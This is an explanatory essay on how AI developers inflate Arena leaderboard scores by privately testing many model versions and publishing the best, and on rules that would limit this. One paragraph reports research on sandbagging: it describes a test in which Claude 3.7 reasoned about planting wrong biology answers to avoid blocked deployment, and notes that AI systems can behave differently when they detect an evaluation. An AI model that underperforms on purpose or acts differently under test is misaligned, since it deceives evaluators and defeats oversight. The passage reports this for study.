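# Comparing AI developers fairly when each chooses which model version is tested

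## How developers, versions and evaluators interact

A comparison of AI models begins when a developer, meaning a company or group that builds models, submits one to an evaluator, such as a public leaderboard, an auditor or a regulator. The evaluator then publishes a ranking or a verdict. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer typically ends a project with several versions of similar overall strength, each better at some tasks than at others. The developer decides which of them the evaluator sees.

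Suppose two developers, North and South, each have three finished versions of a chatbot, and one public ranking will list both products. South submits the version its own staff like best. North submits all three for a private trial and releases the one that scores highest. North's chatbot then ranks above South's. A buyer reading the ranking cannot tell whether North built the better product or ranked higher because it had three chances at a high score instead of one.

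The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a website formerly called LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text-chat table covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Anthropic held eight of the top fifteen places, Google four and Meta three. Some of these entries were the same model under two settings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked seventh with its effort setting on "High", at 1,503 points, and thirteenth without that label, at 1,496.

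### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types any question, and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose paired comparison because it is much easier to ask thousands of strangers which of two answers they prefer than to get them to grade on one consistent scale. The names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not affect the ranking.

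Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that a filter for over-repeated prompts removes around 10% of votes, and that a second filter, for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, catches less than 4%. Since May 2026 Arena has also converted a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons and counted the resulting votes. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them.

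To get from paired votes to one score per model, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor *j* a strength *R*<sub>j</sub> and assumes that

$$\Pr(j \text{ beats } k) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_j} + e^{R_k}}$$

Only the difference between two models' strengths matters. Arena's software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. It gives less weight to votes from pairings that come up often, so that a model's score does not depend on how frequently the site shows it. The published scores use a chess-style scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

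Suppose North's version wins 600 of 1,000 votes against South's. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the fitted gap in strength is ln 1.5, about 0.41, or 70 points on Arena's scale. If South's version beats some third model by the same margin, the formula multiplies the odds to give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. North's version should then beat the third model 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every pair.

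The actual gaps between top-ranked models are smaller than 70 points. In March 2026, Hays, Li and colleagues noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. By mid-November the first and twentieth were 39 points apart, which implies a win rate of about 56%.

Sampling error is large compared with gaps like these. Arena lists a score once it has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 points of score. In its mid-November table, Arena gave the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 ± 10 points on 4,273 votes, and the runner-up 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779. Arena also prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst place that the error margins allow. The spread ran from 1 to 3 for the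 top two models and from 1 to 8 for the third.

### Who moves when, and who knows what

For a developer with unreleased versions, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out roughly this order of moves:

1. The developer trains its versions and tests them in-house.
2. It may send unreleased versions to Arena, each under its own codename. They face publicly available models until their scores settle or the developer withdraws them.
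3. Arena reports the results privately to the developer, shares conversation data with it and takes the versions down.
4. The developer decides what to release. If it releases a version it has tested, Arena can list the score, marked "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in.
5. Buyers, investors and regulators react to the public table.

Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

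Nobody in this sequence observes a version's latent quality, meaning how good it really is on what the evaluator cares about. North has the most information, since it knows how many versions it built, how they did on internal tests and which are near-copies of each other. Arena has the votes, including those on private trials, but Hays and colleagues assume that it cannot tell whether two entries from one developer are truly distinct. The buyer has the published table and, later, experience with the product.

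*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with a similar division of knowledge among six developers, 51 groups of consumers and four types of funder. Scores and market shares are public, each developer's beliefs and plans are private, and true capabilities are hidden from every participant. Consumers choose partly by published score, but their satisfaction depends on true capability. The simulation also assumes that measurements are noisy and that developers publish their highest score so far, so a published score never falls. This modelling choice effectively builds North's behaviour into the market from the start.

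Developers want to rank highly, though not always first overall. According to Hays and colleagues, a developer gains from having the top model in whichever rankings matter to it, such as those for all models, open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) or models below a certain price. This explains why OpenAI put open-weight models on Arena in 2025 that were clearly weaker than its own flagship.

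The evaluator wants an accurate ranking, but it also needs revenue. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. In June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of the service's launch. Dave and colleagues list payment by the evaluated companies as a possible conflict of interest for any evaluator. This is a reason to examine the rules closely, but it isn't evidence that Arena changes scores to favor its customers.

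The ranking has this commercial value because outsiders use it. Hays and colleagues say that consumers, investors and the technology companies themselves treat arena rankings as a credible signal of quality. The Japanese bank MUFG reprinted Arena's table in its weekly AI note in April 2026 (*ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models*). In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, funders direct capital to high scorers, which makes a high score more valuable in the next round. The evidence here shows that people consult the ranking, but it doesn't establish how much a higher place adds to real sales or investment.

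### The developer's choices

Within this order of moves North has five decisions to make.

The first choice is which version to send, and versions can differ in their settings as well as their training. Arena's policy text of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The newer text doesn't include that line.

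North must also decide how many versions to submit. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. North can tune a version to the test, for example by training it on the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors write. It can also choose which results to release, since a version's score stays private unless North makes that version public. It can then sell the version that earned the score or, as Meta did with Llama 4, a different one.

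All five are decisions by people at a company. A separate problem arises when the model itself behaves differently under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI systems that recognise an evaluation and adapt to it, either by complying only while the test lasts or by deliberately scoring low to hide an ability. It cites a test in which Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, reasoned that strong biology answers would block its deployment and planned some wrong answers, but in the end submitted correct ones. Game theory applies to this problem too, but with the AI system as a player. An evaluator can prevent North from swapping versions by checking that the version on sale is identical to the one it tested. That check doesn't help with a model that can tell a test from ordinary use, because the identical model can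 still behave differently after the test. The rest of this analysis concerns the developer's choice.

### Better, or lucky

When North releases the top scorer of three versions, that version may have won because it is better, in which case the trial helped buyers, or because it happened to get voters who favoured it. A measured score is latent quality plus error, so picking the highest score favours both versions with high quality and versions with a large positive error.

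Singh and colleagues tested how much luck alone can affect Arena scores. Most of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a stake in the result, but the test was simple. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between, and none of that gap can be due to quality.

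They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well on internal measures. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap can't be split into 17 points of luck and 21 points of real difference, because each pair gives only one sample of the random error. The margins of error on the second pair, between 18 and 29 points, also overlap, so the higher-scoring version may be better by 38 points, by much less, or not at all.

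New votes would help show whether a high score reflects quality or luck, because real quality shows up again in a second sample, while luck in the first has no tendency to repeat. Arena follows the same logic when it labels a pre-release score "preliminary" until new people have voted.

### The rules as a game

Whether North gains from its private trials depends on the rules and on what South does. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies such problems by starting from a desired result and working out which rules would make self-interested participants produce it. A mechanism is the full set of rules that turns what developers submit and report into a ranking, an approval or a payment. Arena's mechanism includes the Bradley–Terry fit and the terms on private trials and withdrawal.

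Suppose that all of North's and South's versions are equally good, that errors in their scores are independent, and that each developer may privately test either one version or three and publish the best score. If North tests three versions and South tests one, North has a three in four chance of finishing above South, because each of the four scores is equally likely to be the highest.

| North's chance of finishing first | South tests one | South tests three |
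|---|---|---|
| North tests one | 50% | 25% |
| North tests three | 75% | 50% |

Whatever South does, testing three versions instead of one raises North's chance of getting the higher score by 25 percentage points, and the same holds for South. Both will therefore test three unless the extra tests cost more than that advantage is worth. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. Neither developer has a better chance than if both had tested one, but both published scores are now too high, by about 9 points on average if each test collects 1,000 votes.

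The effect on buyers is clearer when one developer's models are better. Suppose all of South's versions are 10 points stronger than North's, again with 1,000 votes per test and the standard error of 11 points calculated above. If each developer enters one version, South finishes first about 74% of the time. If only North picks the best of three, South's chance falls to about 52%. If both pick the best of three, it rises to about 80%. So unequal testing distorts the ranking most, while letting both developers test several versions mainly inflates the scores. Testing three versions each is still an inefficient use of votes, because using the same 3,000 votes per developer to test a single version each would put South first about 87% of the time.

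A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest behaviour serves each participant at least as well as any alternative. Here, honest behaviour means entering only the version that the developer intends to sell. A rule that lets developers publish their best private score is not incentive compatible, as the table shows. A rule that publishes the average of all of a developer's tests would be in the simple case of equally good versions, because North's three tests would no longer give it an edge over South's one. But when versions differ in quality, a developer with one strong version and two experimental ones would get a lower score by testing all three. It would stop submitting experimental versions, including ones that might have turned out better for users.

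## Publishing the best of several private tests

Researchers call North's approach best-of-N selection. A developer tests N versions and publishes only the one with the highest score, so the published score reflects both quality and luck. In 2025 Singh and colleagues argued that the practice distorts Arena's ranking, and Arena replied that the effect is very small. A short calculation separates quality from luck and shows that the two sides were largely measuring different things.

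### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose two copies of a chatbot are equally good, and each copy's test score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The higher of the two scores is 10 points too high unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher score is therefore 5 points too high on average, even though each score alone is right on average. With ten copies, the chance that all ten scores are too low is only 1 in 1,024, so the highest score is almost always 10 points too high.

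The size of the effect in practice depends on how much the versions really differ and how noisy the test is. Suppose the true qualities of a developer's versions follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*, and each test adds an independent error with standard deviation *σ*. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(*τ*² + *σ*²), and the expected highest score is

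$$\mu + \sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\; e(N)$$

where *e*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The first few extra versions therefore add much more than later ones.

Only part of the winner's lead over the average version is real. For normal distributions, the expected real share is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), the fraction of all variation in scores that comes from differences in quality. If quality and error vary equally, a version that scores 30 points above average is on average 15 points better. Applying this share to the expected lead splits the gain in two:

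$$\underbrace{\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\,e(N)}_{\text{quality}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\,e(N)}_{\text{luck}}$$

The gain comes entirely from luck if the versions are identical (*τ* = 0) and entirely from quality if the test is perfectly accurate (*σ* = 0).

The quality part measures the gain over a version picked at random. A developer with good in-house tests would not pick at random, so private trials on Arena would improve its choice by less than the formula implies.

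### The gain in Arena points

A vote between evenly matched models behaves like a coin toss, so after *n* votes the standard error of a win rate is 0.5/√*n*. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 points of score. The standard error of a score is therefore *σ* ≈ 347/√*n* points, provided the opponents' scores are already well measured. This formula agrees with the margins in Arena's mid-November 2026 table. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes, which gives a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% margin of about 10, the same margin Arena printed.

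After 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. The table shows the expected gain over an average version for three values of *τ*, the real spread between a developer's versions.

| Versions tested | Identical versions (*τ* = 0) | *τ* = 10 points | *τ* = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 luck | 4.8 quality + 1.9 luck | 10.8 quality + 1.1 luck |
| 10 | 9.8 luck | 13.0 quality + 5.2 luck | 29.3 quality + 3.0 luck |
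| 27 | 12.7 luck | 16.9 quality + 6.8 luck | 38.1 quality + 3.8 luck |
| 50 | 14.3 luck | 19.0 quality + 7.6 luck | 42.9 quality + 4.3 luck |

As the versions become more different, the total gain rises but the part due to luck shrinks, because real differences more often decide which version wins. For a developer with 27 versions that have a spread of 20 points, the gain is 42 points, and about nine tenths of it is real.

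Luck raises the best score more when each version gets fewer votes. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the gain from publishing the best of 27 identical versions grows from 12.7 points to 22. With 50 identical versions, the gain is 25 points.

### What Singh and colleagues found

Arena removes private trials from the battle data it releases, so Singh and colleagues had to look for these trials on the live site. From January to March 2025, their script opened 5,864 battles, around 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, and as a further precaution the script voted only for ties.

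In this search, the researchers found 64 private models that they could attribute to ten organisations, and 14 that they could not attribute. Meta had 27, Google ten and Amazon seven. They found none from academic labs. On Arena's separate ranking for questions about images, they found another 16 from Meta.

The method relies on models' answers about their own origin, which can be wrong. Five models answered as if they came from OpenAI or Google, but the researchers assigned them to Arena because they were part of an Arena research project. The evidence for two of the 27 Meta models was a single reply each. Still, most of the others gave the same answer many times, and Arena did not dispute the count in its public response.

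It is less clear how many of the 27 were candidates for the same release. Some may have been early drafts or candidates for different products in the Llama 4 family. The abstract for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference describes one provider that tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second. This doesn't show that Meta picked the highest of 27 scores. If it did, and each version had 3,000 votes, luck would account for at most about 13 points of the published score.

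The researchers also cite quick changes at the top of the table. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini retook the lead a day later. The researchers think it unlikely that a company could develop two leading models within a week without testing several in parallel. Their inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since one cannot tell from the dates how many versions Google tried.

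The researchers used a simulation to estimate the benefit of private testing. They drew scores for between 1 and 50 versions from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 runs. The main text of their 2025 preprint gives a gain of roughly 100 points from testing ten versions, but an appendix describing the same simulation gives a gain of 50 points from testing 20.

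A gain of 100 points from testing ten versions and a gain of 50 from testing 20 cannot both be right, because testing more versions cannot lower the expected maximum. The first figure requires a total spread of about 65 points between versions, and the second requires about 27. Neither figure appears in the conference abstract or in the text of the slides that Singh, Nan and colleagues presented at the conference. Neither is a sound estimate of how much private testing adds to a developer's score on Arena.

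A second simulation showed how a developer with weaker models on average could overtake a stronger rival by testing several versions while the rival entered one. According to the formula, with a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes per test, North could match South's expected score by testing ten versions, even if North's average version were 32 points worse. About 29 of those points would come from finding a better version.

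The researchers ran a trial on the live site with real votes. Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart by luck alone. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 38 points apart, and comparing different versions is closer to what a developer would normally do.

### Arena's reply

Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, and that this policy prevents developers from reporting just their highest test score. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) objected that a developer can follow this policy and still look at all its private scores before releasing the version with the highest one.

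Arena then made a more detailed statistical case in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It argued that the simulation by Singh and colleagues only took the maximum of normally distributed numbers, without modeling votes, so the result depended entirely on the spread the researchers had chosen. This criticism is correct, and it explains how the same simulation could produce both a 100-point and a 50-point gain.

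Arena ran its own simulation, using real battle data to set the starting values and entering many identical models. It reported a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, while the formula gives 14. Ties may explain the difference, since a tie that counts as half a win for each side adds less noise than a win or loss. If a third of the votes were ties, the formula would give just under 12.

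The dispute, then, is about versions that differ, since the two sides hardly disagree about identical ones. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues estimate the gain from 50 identical versions at 17.7 points after 3,000 votes, using a common approximation, √(2 ln *N*), that overstates the expected maximum. They also accept there that this gain disappears as the number of votes grows.

In mid-November 2026, 39 points separated first place from twentieth, or about 2 points per place, so an 11-point gain would be worth around five places, though Arena called boosts of this size minimal. Arena's estimate is for 3,000 votes, and some tests had fewer. Arena gave margins of ±27 points for one of the Aya-Vision-8B copies and +18/−22 for the other. If these are 95% margins, they correspond to roughly 600 and 1,200 votes. With 3,000 votes, the margin would be about 12 points.

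Arena argued that the Aya test showed nothing unusual because, with those margins, the intervals for the two copies overlapped. A gap of 17 points is indeed ordinary, since errors of that size would make two identical copies differ by about 14 points on average. (Arena gave the lower score as 1,054, not 1,052, which makes the gap 15.) But Singh and colleagues had said that the copies were identical, so they were not claiming a real difference. Because gaps like this are ordinary, a developer that publishes the better of two such scores gains about 7 points on average.

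Overlapping intervals would be a better defence if the table treated the two scores as tied. Hays and colleagues note that, as of March 2026, Arena did not allow ties in its ranks. A careful reader can see from the rank spread beside each place that the order is uncertain, but one model still appears above the other.

The overlap between the 32B versions' intervals is weak evidence that they were equally good, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the scores differ by more than chance would usually produce. With margins between 18 and 29 points, a 38-point gap is between 1.8 and 2.9 standard errors, so some real difference is likely. Its expected size depends on how much such versions usually vary. With a typical error of 12 points, the formula gives an expected real gap of 28 points if *τ* is 20, but only 16 if *τ* is 10.

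Neither side measured *τ* for any developer's versions. Singh and colleagues use 20 points as an example in their appendix but don't derive it from data. Arena could estimate the spread from its private scores, but it gives no figure in its reply or technical note. Without an estimate, readers can't know whether a developer with 27 versions typically gains 15 points or 40.

### What fresh votes remove

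Arena's strongest argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. How quickly the luck disappears depends on what Arena does with the old votes. If it drops them, the luck goes at once, although the new score is noisy until enough votes arrive. If it pools old and new votes equally, the luck falls in proportion to the old votes' share of the total:

$$\text{remaining luck} = \text{initial luck} \times \frac{n_{\text{private}}}{n_{\text{private}} + n_{\text{fresh}}}$$

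Arena said in its 2025 reply that it had been announcing a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, which implies that it pooled private votes with later ones. With pooling, if 27 identical versions each received 3,000 private votes, the best scorer would start about 13 points too high. The excess would fall to 6 points after 3,000 fresh votes and to just over 1 point after 27,000. Arena is therefore right that the bias goes to zero, but the bias is largest at launch, when a developer is most likely to advertise the score.

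Fresh votes do not remove the quality part. Suppose North tests 27 versions, South tests one, and all 28 come from the same distribution. North has a 27 in 28 chance, or 96%, of publishing the higher score. This is true whether the versions differ in quality or only in luck. What happens later does depend on that:

| All 28 versions come from the same distribution | North ahead at publication | North ahead after unlimited fresh votes |
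|---|---|---|
| Identical versions | 96% | Level with South |
| Spread of 20 points, 3,000 private votes each | 96% | About 95% |

In the second row, North keeps its place because the version it released is probably better than South's. Singh and colleagues describe this lasting advantage as selection bias that does not vanish. That term is misleading for comparing products, because North's score is a fair estimate of what its released version can do on Arena, and anyone who buys that version gets the benefit. Arena made this point in its reply, saying that a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

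The term makes more sense if the purpose is to compare developers. An investor might read North's lead as evidence that it is better at building models, when the two companies' models are equally good on average and North had more of them tested. South may also have had a better version that it never got to test. The ranking would then be accurate for the two released products but a poor guide to what each company could have released.

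Singh and colleagues reported that only some developers knew they could test several versions privately. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. If every developer has the same opportunity, the remaining differences come from how many versions each can afford to build and test. Fresh votes cannot correct unequal access, because they only improve the measurement of versions already chosen.

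Arena also said that any substantial boost must come from "substantial model improvements". The formula supports only the narrower claim that a large, lasting gain must reflect a real difference between versions. Private testing helps the developer find the version that Arena's voters prefer, but it does not improve any version. The version those voters prefer may not be the one that serves other users best.

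### Benchmarks with a fixed set of questions

Best-of-N selection is harder to detect on a public benchmark with fixed questions. A developer can download the questions, test as many versions as it likes on its own computers and submit the one that scores best. No new voters arrive to correct a lucky score, and retesting the same version will mostly reproduce it, because the luck comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

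The top score is somewhat inflated even if every developer submits only one version, because the table puts the highest score first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's questions, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess down to estimate the inflation for the full number of questions.

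On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers estimate that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. During 2025 the top score on that benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across all 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

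To check the method, Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's questions to rank the models and the other half to score them again. The second half served the same purpose as fresh votes on Arena. For first-placed models, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73, so it removes most of the inflation caused by sorting the published scores. It cannot account for versions that a developer tested and never submitted, because their results are not in the data.

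Outsiders do not know how many hidden versions a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. A lead that would still be convincing with 50 hidden versions deserves more trust than one that would be convincing with no more than two.

The expected gain from luck depends on how similar the hidden versions were. On a fixed benchmark, all versions answer the same questions, so a lucky set tends to help them all. If equally good versions have errors with correlation *ρ*, the expected gain falls to √(1 − *ρ*) · *σ* · *e*(*N*). At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 27 versions gains only 0.6 standard errors, compared with 2.0 if the errors were independent. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen examined, 27 related versions required the same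 correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Errors on Arena are closer to independent, because each version gets its own voters and prompts.

The similarity between variants' results is difficult to measure correctly. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. When they pooled all the questions, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying gives each benchmark equal weight, and GSM8K, which is shorter and noisier, produced 91% of the random variation in the combined score. The correlation for that score was only 0.46, which more than doubles the expected gain from luck. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the random sample.

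They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averages six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to pass an ordinary significance test, even assuming its developer had tried only one version. Of the three leads that passed, the third-ranked model's would no longer be significant if its developer had tried three or more versions. Whether the first-ranked model's lead remained significant depended on how similar the hidden versions were. Hidden selection is therefore a secondary problem for most places in the ranking, because the published scores cannot establish the order even without it.

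To judge the few clear leads, a reader would need to know how many versions the developer tried and how they scored. Willison asked for this information to be shown beside Arena's top entries. Arena has it for every version tested on its site, but on a benchmark that developers run themselves, only the developer has it.

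## Rules on private testing and publication

The main ways for an evaluator to limit best-of-N selection are to publish every test result, cap the number of private tests, make developers register their tests in advance, or score the released version again on fresh data. An evaluator has less need for such rules if readers can work out what a developer has left unpublished.

### What a missing result tells readers

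In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that a seller cannot gain by hiding bad news if buyers know the seller has news. Suppose everyone knows that South has tested its chatbot once, and that the score was 1,480, 1,490, 1,500 or 1,510, each equally likely. South can publish the score or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

If buyers took silence to mean an average score of 1,495, South would publish a score of 1,500 or 1,510 and hide anything lower. Buyers would then realise that silence means 1,480 or 1,490, which averages 1,485, so South would do better to publish a 1,490 too. South would then have a reason to stay silent only if it scored 1,480, and buyers could work that out. Economists call this unravelling, and if it always worked, an evaluator would not need a publication rule.

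Unravelling requires buyers to know how many tests took place. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) dropped that assumption in *Strategic Private Experimentation*. In their model, someone trying to persuade a decision maker can run as many private tests as they like and hide bad results, but cannot invent good ones.

Suppose a version is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good version passes a test 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. If South runs one test and publishes a pass, buyers should think its version is 80% likely to be good. Now suppose North can test its version three times, and the ranking shows only one result per product. A good version passes at least once 99% of the time, but a poor one also does so 49% of the time. If North publishes a pass, buyers should therefore think its version is only 67% likely to be good. With ten tests, that figure falls to 53%.

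If buyers can't tell whether a developer ran one test or three, and think both equally likely, they should take any published pass to mean a 72% chance that the version is good. That overstates the chance for North, which ran three tests, and understates it for South, which ran one and should have been given 80%. Hidden tests therefore hurt South as well as the buyers.

If buyers know that North ran three tests and was free to publish every result, they will infer from a single published pass that the other two tests failed. Their estimate then drops to 20%.

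### How buyers can respond

Buyers can also protect themselves by demanding more evidence. In the example, a good version needs 6.25 tests on average to get five passes, while a poor version needs 25. If tests cost enough, a developer with a poor version will give up before reaching five, so five passes are convincing even though buyers never learn how many tests failed. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that the required number of passes rises when tests become cheaper or the developer has more to gain.

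They also show that persuasion becomes impossible if the developer has a lot to gain and can report only a limited number of results. A leaderboard with one score per model comes close to this case, since a high place is valuable and one more private test costs a large company little. The comparison isn't exact, because an Arena score summarises at least 1,000 votes and so contains far more information than a single pass. Also, every test in the model measures the same fixed quality, whereas a developer that tests different versions may find a better one.

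Hidden testing does not always prevent unravelling. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studied a sender whose research effort the receiver cannot see. In the main case, the sender does more research than it would if the receiver could watch, and then discloses everything. As Felgenhauer and Schulte explain, this happens because Henry's sender decides how much research to do before seeing any results. The receiver can work out that amount and notice if any results are missing. A developer on Arena, by contrast, can see a disappointing score and then submit another version.

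A developer may itself benefit if it can prove it has hidden nothing. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender that runs one public test and may then run more in private. In their example, the receiver chooses action 0 if the chance of a good state is below one third, action 3 if it is above two thirds, and action 2 in between. The sender always prefers a higher-numbered action.

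In North's case, these actions could be a customer's order for zero, two or three licences. Suppose that after the public test the customer sees an even chance that the chatbot is good, which is enough to order two. North could then run a private test that settles the question and publish the result only if it is good. If the customer doesn't expect this, the order rises to three after a good result and stays at two after a bad one. But a customer who does expect it will treat silence as a bad sign, and North may lose the order for two.

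Dai and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests. The sender can then run that many and publish them all, even if some are uninformative. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure of the maximum, no equilibrium gives the sender as much as it would get by committing to the public test alone. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds, more favourably, that under general conditions a sender with hidden experiments can still do as well as one with full commitment. Such results are sensitive to which beliefs the receiver is allowed to hold after an unexpected report.

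### What a developer does under each rule

Suppose North has 27 versions and each test collects 3,000 votes. The table shows how North would probably respond to each rule and how much luck would remain in its published score if all the versions were equally good.

| Rule | What North does | Luck in the published score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Tests all 27 and publishes the best score | 12.7 points |
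| Publish every result | Tests only versions whose scores it is willing to show | Depends on the number tested, which readers can see |
| Cap of three tests per release | Chooses three in-house and publishes the best score | 5.4 points |
| Register one candidate in advance | Chooses one in-house and accepts its score | None |
| Rescore on fresh votes only | Tests all 27, releases the best and receives a new score | None |

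Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every result, including those of private variants. Readers could then count North's attempts and allow for them. The evaluator would still need to decide which score sets North's rank, because North would still benefit from making 27 attempts if its highest score counted.

North would probably respond by moving its early tests in-house or to an evaluator with looser rules. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because new people vote on Arena. If a version scored well on North's internal test by luck, that luck will not raise its Arena score.

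The researchers also recommend a public limit on private tests, such as three variants per developer at a time. A limit on simultaneous tests would only slow North down, since it could test 27 versions in nine rounds. To restrict selection, the limit would have to cover all tests before a release. Singh and colleagues say that a limit should accompany publication of all scores.

If everyone knows the cap, buyers also know the largest number of results that North could be hiding. By the logic of Dai and colleagues, North then has a reason to use all three tests and publish the results, even if it has only one serious candidate, because buyers can't tell an unused test from a hidden failure. Some of the votes would be used to test versions that North doesn't intend to sell.

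Registration avoids this waste. Before voting starts, North would list its planned tests and name the version it intends to release. It could still run exploratory tests, but their scores would not count towards the ranking. If North later preferred another version, it would register a new candidate, and the old one would have to stay on the record. Otherwise North could keep registering candidates until one got a high score. Arena could enforce such a register on its own site, but the organisers of a benchmark with downloadable questions could not.

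Rescoring is the only one of the four rules that lets North search among all its versions and still removes the luck, but discarding the old votes makes the score somewhat less precise. Suppose a version has equal numbers of private and fresh votes, and all the versions tested were equally good. If North tested up to 12 versions, a score that pools all the votes has a smaller typical error (root mean square) than one that uses only the fresh votes. Beyond 12, the luck in the old votes outweighs the benefit of the extra data, so the evaluator should drop the old votes.

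A score from fresh votes is enough for buyers. For investors comparing developers, the evaluator can also print the number of private tests beside the score.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has much more experience with registration. Drug companies register some clinical trials before they begin, and US law requires them to report results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), whose figures Dai and colleagues cite, found that only 40.9% of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 reported them within the one-year deadline. A register can show that a result is missing, but that doesn't guarantee the result will be published.

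This figure measures lateness. It doesn't show whether companies were more likely to withhold bad results, or whether they would have withheld more without a register. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) comes closer to answering the second question. It examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, after registration had become common, two did.

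One explanation is that researchers who had to name their main outcome in advance could no longer pick whichever outcome looked best. But this was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and other things changed over the same decades. For example, existing care improved, which made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit. The evidence suggests that registration reduced selective reporting, but it doesn't establish by how much.

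Registration also leaves gaps if it covers only some tests. Dai and colleagues point out that companies can run further trials after a drug is approved without registering them in advance. They cite Merck, which delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. An AI developer could likewise register its Arena tests and run unregistered ones elsewhere.

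### The case for private tests

Singh and colleagues criticize Arena's policy but accept that private testing has some value, because it lets the community try models in development while keeping the models' identities secret before release. A developer that had to publish every result might test only safe, nearly finished versions and miss an unusual one that users would have preferred. Arena argues that developers and the public benefit from early feedback.

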